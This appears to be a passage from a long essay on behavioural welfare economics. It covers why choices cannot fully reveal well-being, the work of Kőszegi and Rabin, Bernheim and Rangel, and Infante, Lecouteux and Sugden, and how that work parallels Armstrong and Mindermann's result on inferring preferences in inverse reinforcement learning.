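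He used the prisoner's dilemma to make the point. Suppose two prisoners each care only about their own sentence. If both stay silent, each gets 2 years, and if both confess, each gets 10. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 20. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two prisoners who follow their own preferences get 10 years each. If both behave as though they cared about each other, they stay silent and get 2. An observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, when each would still most like to go free while the other stays silent.

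Sen's example shows that the preferences the prisoners act on can differ from those that determine how well off they are. More than thirty years later, the Berkeley economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proved that no amount of choice data would let an observer detect such a difference.

### Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin stated what they called a "mathematically trivial theorem": everything a person does, combined with any claim about which situations are good for her, is consistent with her being perfectly rational and maximising her own well-being.

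Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, state the problem formally. Let h(x | X) be a person's well-being if she chooses option x from menu X. She is rational if she always chooses the option on X with the highest h. An economist who wants to know whether a policy helps her has to compare her well-being across menus, because most policies work by changing what she can choose. But in each choice she compares only the options on a single menu.

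The theorem is easy to prove. Suppose that, on every menu, the option she chooses gives her a well-being of 1 and the others give her 0. These numbers fit all her behaviour. Adding 1 to every option on one menu doesn't change her choice from it, because all its options rise equally, but she now gets 2 from that menu and 1 from every other. Since this works for any menu, her behaviour is consistent with any situation being the best one for her.

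Economists usually avoid this conclusion by assuming *menu independence*, which means that an option is worth the same to a person whatever else she could have chosen. An apple would then give her the same well-being whether or not cake was available. If she is rational, her choices can show that this assumption is false, but no pattern of choices can show that it is true. She would show it to be false, for instance, if she chose an apple over a pear but switched to the pear when someone added cake to the menu.

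### Cake or a painful death

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the theorem with a woman who always chooses cake over a painful early death. The numbers below are one way to fill in their example.

| Outcome | Ordinary preferences | Strange preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Death, when she had no alternative | 0 | 10 |
| Cake, when she had no alternative | 5 | 5 |
| Cake, when she could have chosen death | 5 | 5 |
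| Death, when she could have chosen cake | 0 | 0 |

Under either set of preferences, she chooses cake whenever she has the choice. But under the strange preferences, she would be best off if somebody killed her without giving her a choice.

An observer might try to find out which preferences she has by offering her two menus, one with only death on it and another with both cake and death. A woman with the strange preferences would pick the second menu and eat the cake, as a woman with ordinary preferences would. Death with no alternative is worth 10 to her, but she can't get that by picking the first menu, because the choice between menus gave her an alternative. Dying when she could have had cake is worth 0 to her.

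Adding more stages doesn't help. She can end up with no alternative to death only if someone else puts her in that position, and then she has made no choice that the observer could learn from. Kőszegi and Rabin prove this for all preferences that depend only on which outcomes a person could have brought about and which one she did, however many steps it took. If two sets of such preferences lead to the same choices from simple menus, they lead to the same choices in every more elaborate procedure.

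Nobody believes in the strange preferences, and Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) are happy to reject them by common sense. But an economist who does this relies on a belief about what is good for people that did not come from their choices. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* discusses the example under the heading "The Impossibility of Skinnerian Welfare Economics", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to study behaviour without appealing to the mind.

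### Guilt, envy and temptation

Other preferences of this kind are much more plausible. Suppose the dieter gets 3 from buying cake. Going without it is worth only 1 when the bakery is open, because she spends the evening thinking about what she missed, but 4 when the bakery is closed. She would be better off if it closed. She could walk home another way, but she might never do so because she finds it humiliating to admit that she can't trust herself. Kőszegi and Rabin describe people like this, who never restrict their own options but would be happier if somebody else did. An observer who applied Ke's test to her choice of route would wrongly conclude that she likes having the bakery there.

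In experiments on sharing money, most people would rather get $11 while a stranger gets $25 than get $10 each. They may strongly dislike getting less than the stranger, and choose the unequal split only because they would feel even worse about hurting the stranger. Researchers who look only at the choice might infer that people don't much mind getting less than someone else. In a 1989 survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people reported being less satisfied with a settlement when the other side got more, even if their own share was the same.

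A person's choices about information can be equally uninformative. Suppose a fan can find out whether a film star has checked into a drug clinic, as rumoured. Her choices can show whether she would rather know than go on wondering, but not whether she would be happier if the rumour were true.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the *Non-Comparability Problem*, because a person may feel guilt or pride about an outcome she chose that she wouldn't feel if someone else had chosen it. They also consider people whose feelings vary from one stage of a decision to the next. Someone might feel guilty about ordering a rich dish, less guilty about picking the restaurant, and hardly guilty at all about picking the cuisine. Researchers who study choices between menus usually assume that the earliest stage has no emotional effect. Bernheim and colleagues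 prove that, however many stages researchers observe, they cannot use the choices to determine how much the person values the dish itself or to test that assumption.

To see how much this matters in practice, they ran an online experiment in which participants divided small sums with a partner. In one round, a participant could take $2 and give the partner $0.50, or take $4 and give nothing. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. Participants rated seven feelings, including guilt, pride and financial satisfaction, for each option. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much weight participants gave each feeling, then used those weights to compare how well off participants were in different rounds.

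Participants were better off with a given division when the computer picked it without showing them the alternative, and the difference was larger for the less equal divisions. An economist who relied on choices alone would therefore overestimate how much people gain from the fairer option, and might even conclude that they would want to be assigned it when they would prefer the other. Letting participants opt out of the game did not solve the problem, because having that option made playing less attractive.

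These results suggest that guilt and temptation can make a measurable difference, at least when people divide a few dollars. They depend on the assumptions that people care only about how they expect to feel and that self-reports capture those feelings well enough. Bernheim and colleagues' method doesn't contradict Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem, because it uses evidence and assumptions beyond choices.

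### Bernheim's version

Bernheim had already developed Kőszegi and Rabin's argument in a 2008 lecture, published the following year. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives a formula that shows how completely choice and well-being can come apart:

well-being = f(x) − α × [the highest g available − g(x)].

Here x is the option the person chooses, g(x) measures how virtuous it is, and f(x) is what it is worth to her apart from guilt. The part in brackets is how far her choice falls short of the most virtuous option on the menu, and α measures how guilty this makes her feel. Kőszegi and Rabin had used almost the same formula to describe people dividing money, and both versions draw on a model of temptation that the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001.

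Suppose a woman can split £10 evenly with a friend or keep it all. Apart from guilt, the even split is worth 5 to her and keeping everything is worth 10. The even split has a virtue of 1, keeping everything has a virtue of 0, and α is 20.

| Situation | Well-being |
|---|---|
| She chooses the even split | 5 − 20 × (1 − 1) = 5 |
| She chooses to keep everything | 10 − 20 × (1 − 0) = −10 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 − 20 × (0 − 0) = 10 |

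She always chooses the even split, but she would be twice as well off if someone else gave her all the money. If the values of f were swapped, with 10 for the even split and 5 for keeping everything, she would make the same choice, but she would be worse off if someone else gave her everything.

When α is large enough, g determines every choice she makes. Since she always picks the most virtuous option, she never feels guilt, and her well-being depends only on f. An economist could learn from her behaviour how she ranks options by virtue, but nothing about f except that differences in it are too small to outweigh the guilt. Bernheim concludes that her well-being is "completely unidentified". Yet her choices satisfy all the standard consistency axioms, because she always maximises g. Sen's prisoners are in a similar position if g stands for the rule they follow and f for the sentence each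 of them wants.

Bernheim considers several assumptions that would rule out such cases. One is that the woman feels the same about an outcome whether she or her adviser chooses it, in which case the adviser should do whatever she would do. But this assumes away the relief of not being responsible for the decision, which makes the difference in the example.

### Allowing for mistakes as well

The woman in these examples always does what is best for her, given the menu. Bernheim warns that if economists also allow choices to diverge from preferences, identifying well-being "can only become more problematic".

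He describes a person as having one or more objectives, a ranking of the options under each objective, and a process that turns these rankings into choices. An economist who knows the process can sometimes infer the rankings from the choices. If the process is unknown, many combinations of processes and rankings will fit the same choices.

In one of Bernheim's examples, one ranking describes what is good for a person, but her decisions follow an entirely unrelated ranking. In another, a "masochistic" decision process always selects the option she ranks lowest. If economists refuse to rule out such a process, they can reverse any theory of what is good for her. Bernheim accepts that readers may be comfortable excluding both examples. But they then have to decide which processes to allow, and they cannot work that out from her choices.

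Less contrived processes cause the same difficulty. In a common variant of hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of everything after today by a fixed number, say 0.5, and doesn't otherwise discount the future. Suppose cake is worth 3 to the dieter on the day she eats it, and skipping it is worth 5 the day after. A week ahead, she compares 1.5 with 2.5 and plans to skip the cake, but at the counter she compares 3 with 2.5 and buys it.

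On one reading, she is irrationally drawn to immediate rewards, so buying the cake is a mistake. On another, she values each day half as much as the day before, so buying the cake is right and her mistake was the plan, which she made because she was irrationally anxious about the distant future. Bernheim describes six interpretations of this discounting model, including some in which several selves compete or bargain with each other. All six predict the same choices but have different implications for her welfare, so an economist who finds that her behaviour fits one interpretation has no more reason to believe it than the other five.

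In 2008 Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman responded to this kind of ambiguity by drawing weaker conclusions from choices. They treated a choice as the result of a vote among a person's conflicting motives. If the dieter always picks cake over fruit, they would conclude only that most of her motives favour cake. This rules out fruit being better for her in every respect, but leaves open that cake is. Bernheim points out that the motives in the minority might still matter more to her well-being.

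Kőszegi and Rabin had shown that the ambiguity also works in the other direction, since an economist can always reinterpret mistakes as unusual tastes. Suppose a gambler has just seen a coin land heads three times. She prefers a ticket that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails to one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. After three tails, her preference reverses. Most people would say she wrongly thinks a run of heads makes tails more likely. But an economist who insists she is rational can say she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. He can also match any conclusion about her welfare. If the mistaken-belief explanation implies that she would be better off betting on a fresh coin, he can add that she enjoys betting more when she hasn't seen any flips.

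Kőszegi and Rabin think the theory of mistakes is better economics because economists can apply it to new cases without assuming a new taste for each. But they think economists can sometimes judge a policy without settling whether a choice was a mistake. Someone who could measure how well off people are with and without a local bakery could decide whether to allow one without knowing whether buying cake is a mistake. Those measurements would have to come from something other than choices.

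Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead define welfare directly in terms of choice. Roughly, they count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

### How the results compare

Bernheim's account of decision-making matches Armstrong and Mindermann's almost term for term. His rankings correspond to their reward function, his process to their planner, and his complete record of choices to their policy. When he asks which processes an economist should allow, he is asking for what they call a normative assumption. He describes a person whose decisions follow an unrelated ranking, which resembles their indifferent planner, which produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. His masochistic process resembles their planner that pursues the reverse of the reward function.

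| | Kőszegi and Rabin | Bernheim, allowing mistakes | Armstrong and Mindermann |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows | Her choice from every menu, including menus of menus | Her choice in every decision problem | What she would do in every situation, and how the world works |
| What he holds fixed | She does what is best for her, given the menu | She has one or more rankings of the options | She has a reward function |
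| What he can adjust to fit the data | How each menu affects her well-being | The process that turns her rankings into choices | The planner |
| What he cannot learn | Which menu is best for her | Which options are best for her | Anything about her reward function |

Kőszegi and Rabin's observer still learns something about the woman's preferences, since her choice from each menu shows which option on it is best for her. Their theorem is closer to the ambiguity that remains when an observer knows exactly how a person makes decisions. Adding 1 to the value of every option on a menu doesn't change her choice, for the same reason that potential shaping doesn't. The relative who could not tell whether a woman would be better off at home or above the shop faced the same kind of question that Kőszegi and Rabin ask about menus.

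Compared with Bernheim's argument, the arbitrary planner of 2018 was more a new formalism than a new idea. Bernheim makes the point in a paragraph, while Armstrong and Mindermann prove it as a theorem. Their proof is no harder than Kőszegi and Rabin's, and they also call it trivial. Sequences of decisions were not entirely new either, since Kőszegi and Rabin allow for decisions with any number of stages and Bernheim discusses plans that span a lifetime. But Armstrong and Mindermann used Markov decision processes, so their result applied directly to IRL.

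The lower limit on regret, which Armstrong and Mindermann adopted from Everitt and colleagues, has no counterpart in the economists' arguments. But the most important addition in 2018 was Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity cannot replace assumptions about what people want. Economists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Kőszegi and Rabin call the gambler's false belief a parsimonious explanation of her bets, and Bernheim mentions in passing that simplicity might favour one set of decision processes over a broader one. The 2018 argument does not undermine Kőszegi and Rabin's use of simplicity, because it applies to an observer who makes no assumption like theirs that the gambler values money equally whichever way the coin lands.

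Armstrong and Mindermann cite Samuelson's 1948 article and Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, but not Kőszegi and Rabin or Bernheim and Rangel. Armstrong and Mindermann describe revealed preference as an often acceptable approximation that behavioural economists have criticised. This description omits the economists who accepted those criticisms and asked what choices could still reveal about well-being, and whose answers were closest to Armstrong and Mindermann's.

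### Whether economists should ask about well-being at all

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) thought economists had no need to solve this problem. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, they argue that economics and psychology address different questions. Economists use a utility function to describe what people choose, not what they feel or what happens in their brains, so evidence about feelings or brains cannot refute it.

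Gul and Pesendorfer (2007), in *Welfare without Happiness*, apply this view to welfare. In their account, an economist who says that a change would make someone better off means that the person would choose it. This definition helps economists study institutions, because an arrangement that everyone would choose to replace may not last. Economists don't have to decide whether people would be happier under a different arrangement, which Gul and Pesendorfer see as a task for a therapist.

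Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem does not refute this position. If "better off" means only "would choose", there is no further fact about well-being that choices could fail to reveal. An economist who uses the words this way can accept the theorem and continue working as before.

The *American Economic Review* published opposing articles by Gul and Pesendorfer and by Kőszegi and Rabin back to back in May 2007. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that economists already make claims about well-being when they teach millions of students that interfering with free exchange can make people worse off. Economists justify this by assuming that people choose what is good for them. Kőszegi and Rabin think it is not modest to keep teaching this while refusing to consider evidence that people make mistakes. They add in their 2008 chapter that some policymakers want institutions to reflect people's values even when people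 don't act on them, and that economists can help.

Other critics questioned whether economics is as separate from psychology as Gul and Pesendorfer suggest. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already has content that no choice procedure could reveal, and that economists use other evidence to study it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2006, agreed that results in one field cannot contradict results in another if the two study entirely different things, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he objected that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

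Gul and Pesendorfer's position is consistent, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to act on another person's behalf. Asking what an employee would choose does not settle whether her company should enrol her in its pension plan by default, because her choice may depend on the default. For an economist who holds this view, "the dieter would be better off if the bakery closed" can only mean that she would choose to close it.

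Welfare economists had therefore faced the central problem a decade before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, and disagreed about how to handle it. Kőszegi and Rabin thought the extra assumptions were usually reasonable and wanted their colleagues to state them openly. Gul and Pesendorfer thought economists could do without them.

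## How welfare economists judge well-being despite mistakes

Governments have to decide how heavily to tax cigarettes, and employers have to set default pension contributions, even if no one can prove what smokers and employees want. The economists who advise them need to use choices as evidence without assuming that people never make mistakes. Most still assume that people choose well under certain conditions, such as when their choices are consistent or when they understand what is on offer. Their conclusions depend heavily on which conditions they pick.

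### Ranking options by unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Like Gul and Pesendorfer, they define welfare by choice and make no claim about what goes on in her mind, but they allow her choices to conflict. Her choices conflict when she chooses differently from the same menu under different *ancillary conditions*. These are features of a decision, such as a default or the order of the options, that may affect her choice but that her adviser treats as irrelevant to her welfare.

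Suppose a cafeteria sells cake, fruit and a stale sandwich. A customer takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter, and never takes the sandwich if either of the others is on sale. Cake and fruit therefore both rank above the sandwich, but they are unranked against each other, because she has chosen each when she could have had the other. The manager learns that he shouldn't replace the cake with sandwiches, but not whether to put the cake or the fruit at the front.

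The size of the gap depends on how much her choices conflict. Suppose one person gave both median prices from the mug experiment, $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. The criterion would rank the mug above $2 and below $9 for her, but would not rank it against $5. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as such conflicts shrink, their criterion approaches the standard one.

The method also works when choices are circular. Suppose a shopper chooses phone A over phone B, B over C, and C over A, but chooses B when all three are on sale. A does not rank above B, because she has chosen B when A was available. B ranks above C because she never chooses C when B is available, and C likewise ranks above A because she never chooses A when C is available. The ranking itself can never be circular. If it were, every option in the circle would rank below another, so she could choose nothing from a menu of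 just those options, yet she has to choose something. The ranking can still be odd, since B ranks above C and C above A, but B and A are unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that no criterion can rank more pairs than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice. Ranking fruit above cake, for instance, would imply that the customer was wrong whenever she took cake with the fruit in reach. They accept leaving some pairs unranked so that they never overrule a choice. In another of their examples, a shopper buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. She may have been overwhelmed, or may not have wanted jam much, so they don't rank buying the jam against buying nothing.

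Someone still has to decide which features are ancillary. If "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different goods, the customer's choices don't conflict, but the manager can't learn anything from them about cake in general. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is a feature of the car. "Chosen by her on Tuesday" would become "chosen by her adviser on Tuesday", so the date is a feature of the act of choosing, and is ancillary. This is a sensible test for anchors and defaults. But it also makes it irrelevant that she made the choice herself, which excludes the guilt and relief that Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem relies on.

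### Setting mistaken choices aside

If a person makes the same mistake every time, her choices don't conflict. Norma always takes the wrong box because she misremembers what is in it, so the criterion would rank that box above the other. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let economists discard *suspect* choices, in which the person was wrong about what she was choosing between, for example because she wasn't paying attention, forgot a fact or misjudged the consequences.

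Welfare economists use the example of American visitors to Britain who are injured or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. This mistake doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, so an economist who wants to know how they value their safety should look at what they do when they are paying attention.

Bernheim and Rangel want economists to use evidence from outside the choices themselves when judging which choices are mistakes. Suppose a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye specialist certifies that he is blind, he could not have read the writing, so the first choice is the better guide. Often a simple test of what the person knew would be enough. In earlier work on addiction, they cited evidence that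 repeated drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so it malfunctions around cues such as the place where someone usually takes the drug. They concluded that economists should rely on choices an addict makes away from those cues.

On this definition, people make mistakes only by misunderstanding their options. That covers the dieter with the mislabelled cake, but not obviously the dieter whose self-control failed, since she knew exactly what she was buying. One economist may trust the plan she made last week, reasoning that she could think clearly away from the cake, while another may trust the purchase, reasoning that people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them.

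Asking her which of the two choices should count doesn't settle this. She would have to answer before she reached the counter, so her answer would be another decision made in advance, and the dispute is about whether to trust those. Someone could ask her to choose between that answer and the purchase, but the same question would arise about the new choice, and about every one after it. An economist also can't go by what she does most often, because the unusual occasion may be the one on which somebody explained the options properly.

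Discarding choices fills the gaps in the ranking but brings back the original problem. If the manager decides that cake at the front distracts people, he will discard the choices customers make with the cake there and rank fruit above cake. If he decides that fruit at the front makes people feel watched, he will discard the choices they make with the fruit there and rank cake above fruit. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each decision is an assumption about the planner.

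Evidence helps more in some cases than in others. Whether the dieter read the label is a factual question, and an economist can ask her what was on it. A brain scan can show that an addict's forecasts change around a cue, but calling the change a malfunction requires a judgment about what the forecasts should be. Bernheim and Rangel argue that economists should state these judgments openly and check how much their conclusions depend on them.

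### Using bets to find false beliefs

Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can infer people's mistakes and preferences together if they start with obvious preferences. Nearly everyone would rather have more money, and hardly anyone cares for its own sake whether a coin lands heads or tails. In their example, they use these two assumptions to infer what a gambler believes about a coin, and then use her beliefs to infer which fruit she likes.

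They write (85, 120) for a ticket that pays $85 if the next flip is heads and $120 if it is tails. These are her choices.

| Flips she has just seen | Ticket she takes | Ticket she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | (85, 120) | (120, 90) |
| Three tails | (120, 85) | (90, 120) |
| None | (120, 90) | (85, 120) |
| None | (90, 120) | (120, 85) |

With no flips to go on, she takes whichever ticket has the better prizes. After three heads, she gives up money to have the larger prize on tails. If p is the probability she gives to heads and she values each dollar equally, her choice means that

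85p + 120(1 − p) > 120p + 90(1 − p),

so p is less than 30 ÷ 65, or about 46%. Even if extra dollars matter less to her as she gets richer, p must be below 50%, because she would lose more by missing the large prize on heads than she would gain by having it on tails. After three tails, by the same reasoning, she thinks heads more likely. This mistake is the *gambler's fallacy*.

Kőszegi and Rabin then replace the money with fruit. After three heads, she prefers a ticket that gives 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that gives 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she prefers 4 oranges on heads and 4 apples on tails to 5 apples on heads and 5 oranges on tails. With no flips, she takes the tickets with five pieces of fruit.

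An observer who assumed that she knew the coin was fair would be baffled, since she gives up a piece of fruit for nothing. Once he knows about the fallacy, the choices make sense. Each time, she pays to have the oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she must like oranges more than apples. Suppose that after three heads she gives heads a 40% chance, and that an apple is worth 1 to her and an orange w. Then

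0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 4w > 0.4 × 5w + 0.6 × 5,

so an orange is worth more than 3.5 apples. The observer can predict that she will take the orange when no coin is involved. He can also say that she would be better off without the bets she makes after a run, which he could not infer from the choices if he took her to be rational.

The method also applies to people's beliefs about themselves. Köszegi and Rabin suggest paying someone a small sum if she correctly predicts which dish she will order later. If she predicts a full meal whenever she is hungry and a starter whenever she is full, but later orders according to her hunger at the time, she underestimates how much her wishes will change. A 2002 study by Louis Giordano and colleagues provides evidence of this among heroin addicts. The addicts offered less money for a future dose of a heroin substitute when they had recently had one than when they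 were craving it, although the dose would come at the same time and in the same circumstances.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the gambler does not simply enjoy such bets, much as Savage did when he separated beliefs from utilities. The assumption is easy to accept for coins. The method also needs a fact the person can be wrong about, which here is the coin's fairness. But a dieter might bet correctly that she will buy cake tomorrow, know what is in it, and buy it. Her bets would reveal no false belief, so they would not help the economist tell whether her purchase was a lapse.

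### Models of how people decide

Other economists start with a full description of how people decide and work backwards from choices to the preferences behind them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a general version of this approach that Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2008. In this version, a person has underlying preferences that don't depend on how a problem looks. The *frame*, which is much the same as an ancillary condition, triggers the rules of thumb she uses to choose. An economist who knows these rules can sometimes recover her preferences.

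Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed one such process in 2007, in which people apply two criteria in a fixed order. It can explain the phone shopper's circle. Suppose A is the best phone and costs £300, B is second best at £220, and C is the worst at £140. She first rules out any phone that costs over £100 more than another on sale, then takes the best of what remains. She takes A over B and B over C, because each is the better phone and costs only £80 more. When the choice is between A and C, she rules out A because it costs £160 more, and takes C. With all three on sale, she rules out A for the same reason and takes B.

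If she cares about quality and the price rule is only a shortcut, A is best for her and C is worst. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks C above A, because she never chooses A when C is available. But if the price rule reflects a reasonable worry about money, she may be right to choose C. The model predicts the same purchases either way, so an economist who uses it to judge her welfare has to decide which step reflects her values.

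In their 2012 model of limited attention, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay assumed instead that removing an option someone hasn't noticed does not change which other options she notices. Suppose a woman picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and cocoa, but picks cocoa when the café runs out of coffee. If she had not noticed the coffee, its absence would have made no difference. So she noticed it, chose tea anyway, and must prefer tea to coffee. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the two unranked if she ever chose coffee when tea was also on the menu. Under the attention model, she still prefers tea and chose coffee because she overlooked the tea.

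The model also supports fewer conclusions about the shopper who bought the flashy peanuts because she hadn't seen the cheaper packet. Taking away the cheaper packet wouldn't change her purchase, so an economist using the model would not infer which she prefers. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would rank the flashy packet higher, unless the economist first discarded that choice.

Some of these models could guide life-and-death decisions. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. Suppose she said that ten more years of life for certain would be as good as a 70% chance of twenty years and a 30% chance of immediate death. Taken literally, her answer means that ten years are worth 0.7 times as much to her as twenty. But people often treat large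 probabilities as smaller than they are. If the survey suggests that she treats 70% as though it were 53%, ten years are worth only 0.53 times as much to her as twenty.

The doctor can now give her ten years for certain or a 60% chance of twenty. He should choose the certain ten years on the literal reading and take the risk on the corrected one. If she were awake, she would probably refuse the risk, because she would treat 60% as a smaller chance too. The correction is right if she is misjudging probabilities rather than placing a special value on certainty. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that expected utility is the correct standard, so they treat her departure from it as a bias.

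### Choices with and without a suspected error

Experimenters can sometimes remove a suspected error and see what people do without it. American shops usually display prices before sales tax and add the tax at the till. In 2006 Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft put labels showing the price including the 7.375% tax on about 750 products, such as cosmetics and deodorants, in a California supermarket for three weeks. Sales of the labelled products fell by about 8% compared with other products and other shops, although the labelled products cost no more than before. Most shoppers surveyed knew roughly what the tax was, so the labels seem to have reminded people of the tax more than they informed them about it.

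To judge welfare from this, an economist assumes that people choose correctly when they can see the tax. Suppose a lipstick costs $10 plus 74 cents in tax, and a shopper values it at $10.40. If she overlooks the tax, she buys it and loses 34 cents. If the label shows the tax, she doesn't buy it. The assumption is plausible here because the tax is part of the price and few people would want to ignore it.

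In a 2015 study, Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky asked more than a thousand Americans to choose between efficient and traditional light bulbs at various prices, and gave some of them information about running costs before they chose again. The information raised what people would pay for the efficient bulb by a little over $2 on average. A second experiment, with shoppers in stores, found no clear effect. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that moderate subsidies might make people better off, but that lack of information and attention alone did not justify banning traditional bulbs. Many people still wanted traditional bulbs after learning the running costs, and a ban would have taken that option away from them.

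With defaults, neither choice is clearly the informed one. In a 2020 paper, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck start with the people whom the default does not affect. In Madrian and Shea's pension study, 49% of employees joined when they had to sign up, and 86% joined when they were enrolled unless they opted out. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and nobody joins only when joining takes effort, then of every 100 employees, 49 would join under either rule, 14 would stay out under either, and 37 would follow the default.

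If the 63 who ignore the default know what they want, 49 of them, or 78%, want the pension. We don't know what the other 37 want, so the share of all employees who want it could be anywhere from 49%, if none of the 37 do, to 86%, if all of them do. It is 78% only if those who follow the default are just as likely to want the pension as those who don't. Researchers can adjust for differences they can observe, such as age and pay, but people who follow defaults may also differ in ways researchers can't observe. Some may not have formed a preference at all.

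### Whether people want to obey the axioms

Savage made the choices Allais predicted, although they broke the axioms of his own theory. Infante and colleagues describe how he then rewrote the gambles as prizes for a single draw from a hundred lottery tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
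| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In the table, the two gambles in each pair differ only if one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, and the difference is the same in both pairs. Savage reversed his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 and said he had corrected an error, though he admitted that his original preferences still attracted him.

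Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people react as he did. They first asked participants which of several rules, including transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow. Any rule a participant selected might be used to make a choice for them, with real money at stake, so they had a reason to select only rules they agreed with. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had selected, and let them change the choice, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

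About 85% of participants wanted to follow each of the six standard axioms. Only about 10% selected the reversed versions, such as one requiring anyone who picks A over B and B over C to pick C over A, so participants were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown. But those who wanted to follow an axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't want to. When they saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

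This is better evidence of error than an economist's opinion that a choice looks irrational, because the people themselves chose the standard and applied it. It still assumes that their later, better-informed choices are the ones that count. Nielsen and Rehbeck state this assumption, and they do not conclude that all violations are mistakes. Consistency alone also doesn't show which choice was wrong. Savage could also have satisfied his axioms by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

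### A rational agent inside a faulty one

Infante and colleagues think much of this research rests on an unrealistic picture of people. The common method, which they call *preference purification*, is to treat inconsistent choices as errors, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and use the result to measure her welfare. This makes sense only if her preferences would have been consistent without the errors. On their account, the method assumes an *inner rational agent* that reasons perfectly but is trapped in a psychological shell, which gives it bad information and carries out its decisions badly.

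They don't object to every claim that someone made a mistake. Some energy companies sell identical gas or electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Calling this an error is reasonable because the bills give an objective ranking. There is no similar ranking of a mug against money. The gap between $7.12 and $3.12 may be irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

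The main argument of Infante and colleagues concerns Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* made defaults and displays popular with governments, would judge Joe's welfare by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe, and ask whether the position of the cake would still affect him.

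SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But calculation may not tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment, so he may be unable to rank the two. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If someone insists that a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner can invent one, but there is no reason to think Joe had that ranking all along.

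Infante and colleagues add that psychology does not support the idea of an inner agent. The tendency to notice what is at the front explains Joe's choice of cake and his choice of fruit equally well, so neither choice shows what he would prefer without psychological influences. Some economists appeal to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and mostly helps the fast one when it gets into difficulty. The theory does not imply that the slow system could produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

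The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended purification by treating preferences as judgments, which sound reasoning can correct. Infante and colleagues point out that he also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked. In their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification differently, by distinguishing whether a person reasons rationally from whether her attitudes form a rational pattern. On this view, an economist can ask what her attitudes would be if they were coherent, without assuming that there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

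That reply deals with the psychological objection better than with SuperReasoner, since several coherent patterns might fit Joe equally well. Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, raises another problem for economists who use preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. He argues that inconsistency makes preferences less trustworthy as evidence but doesn't justify removing the inconsistencies and trusting what is left.

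### Sugden's alternative and the replies

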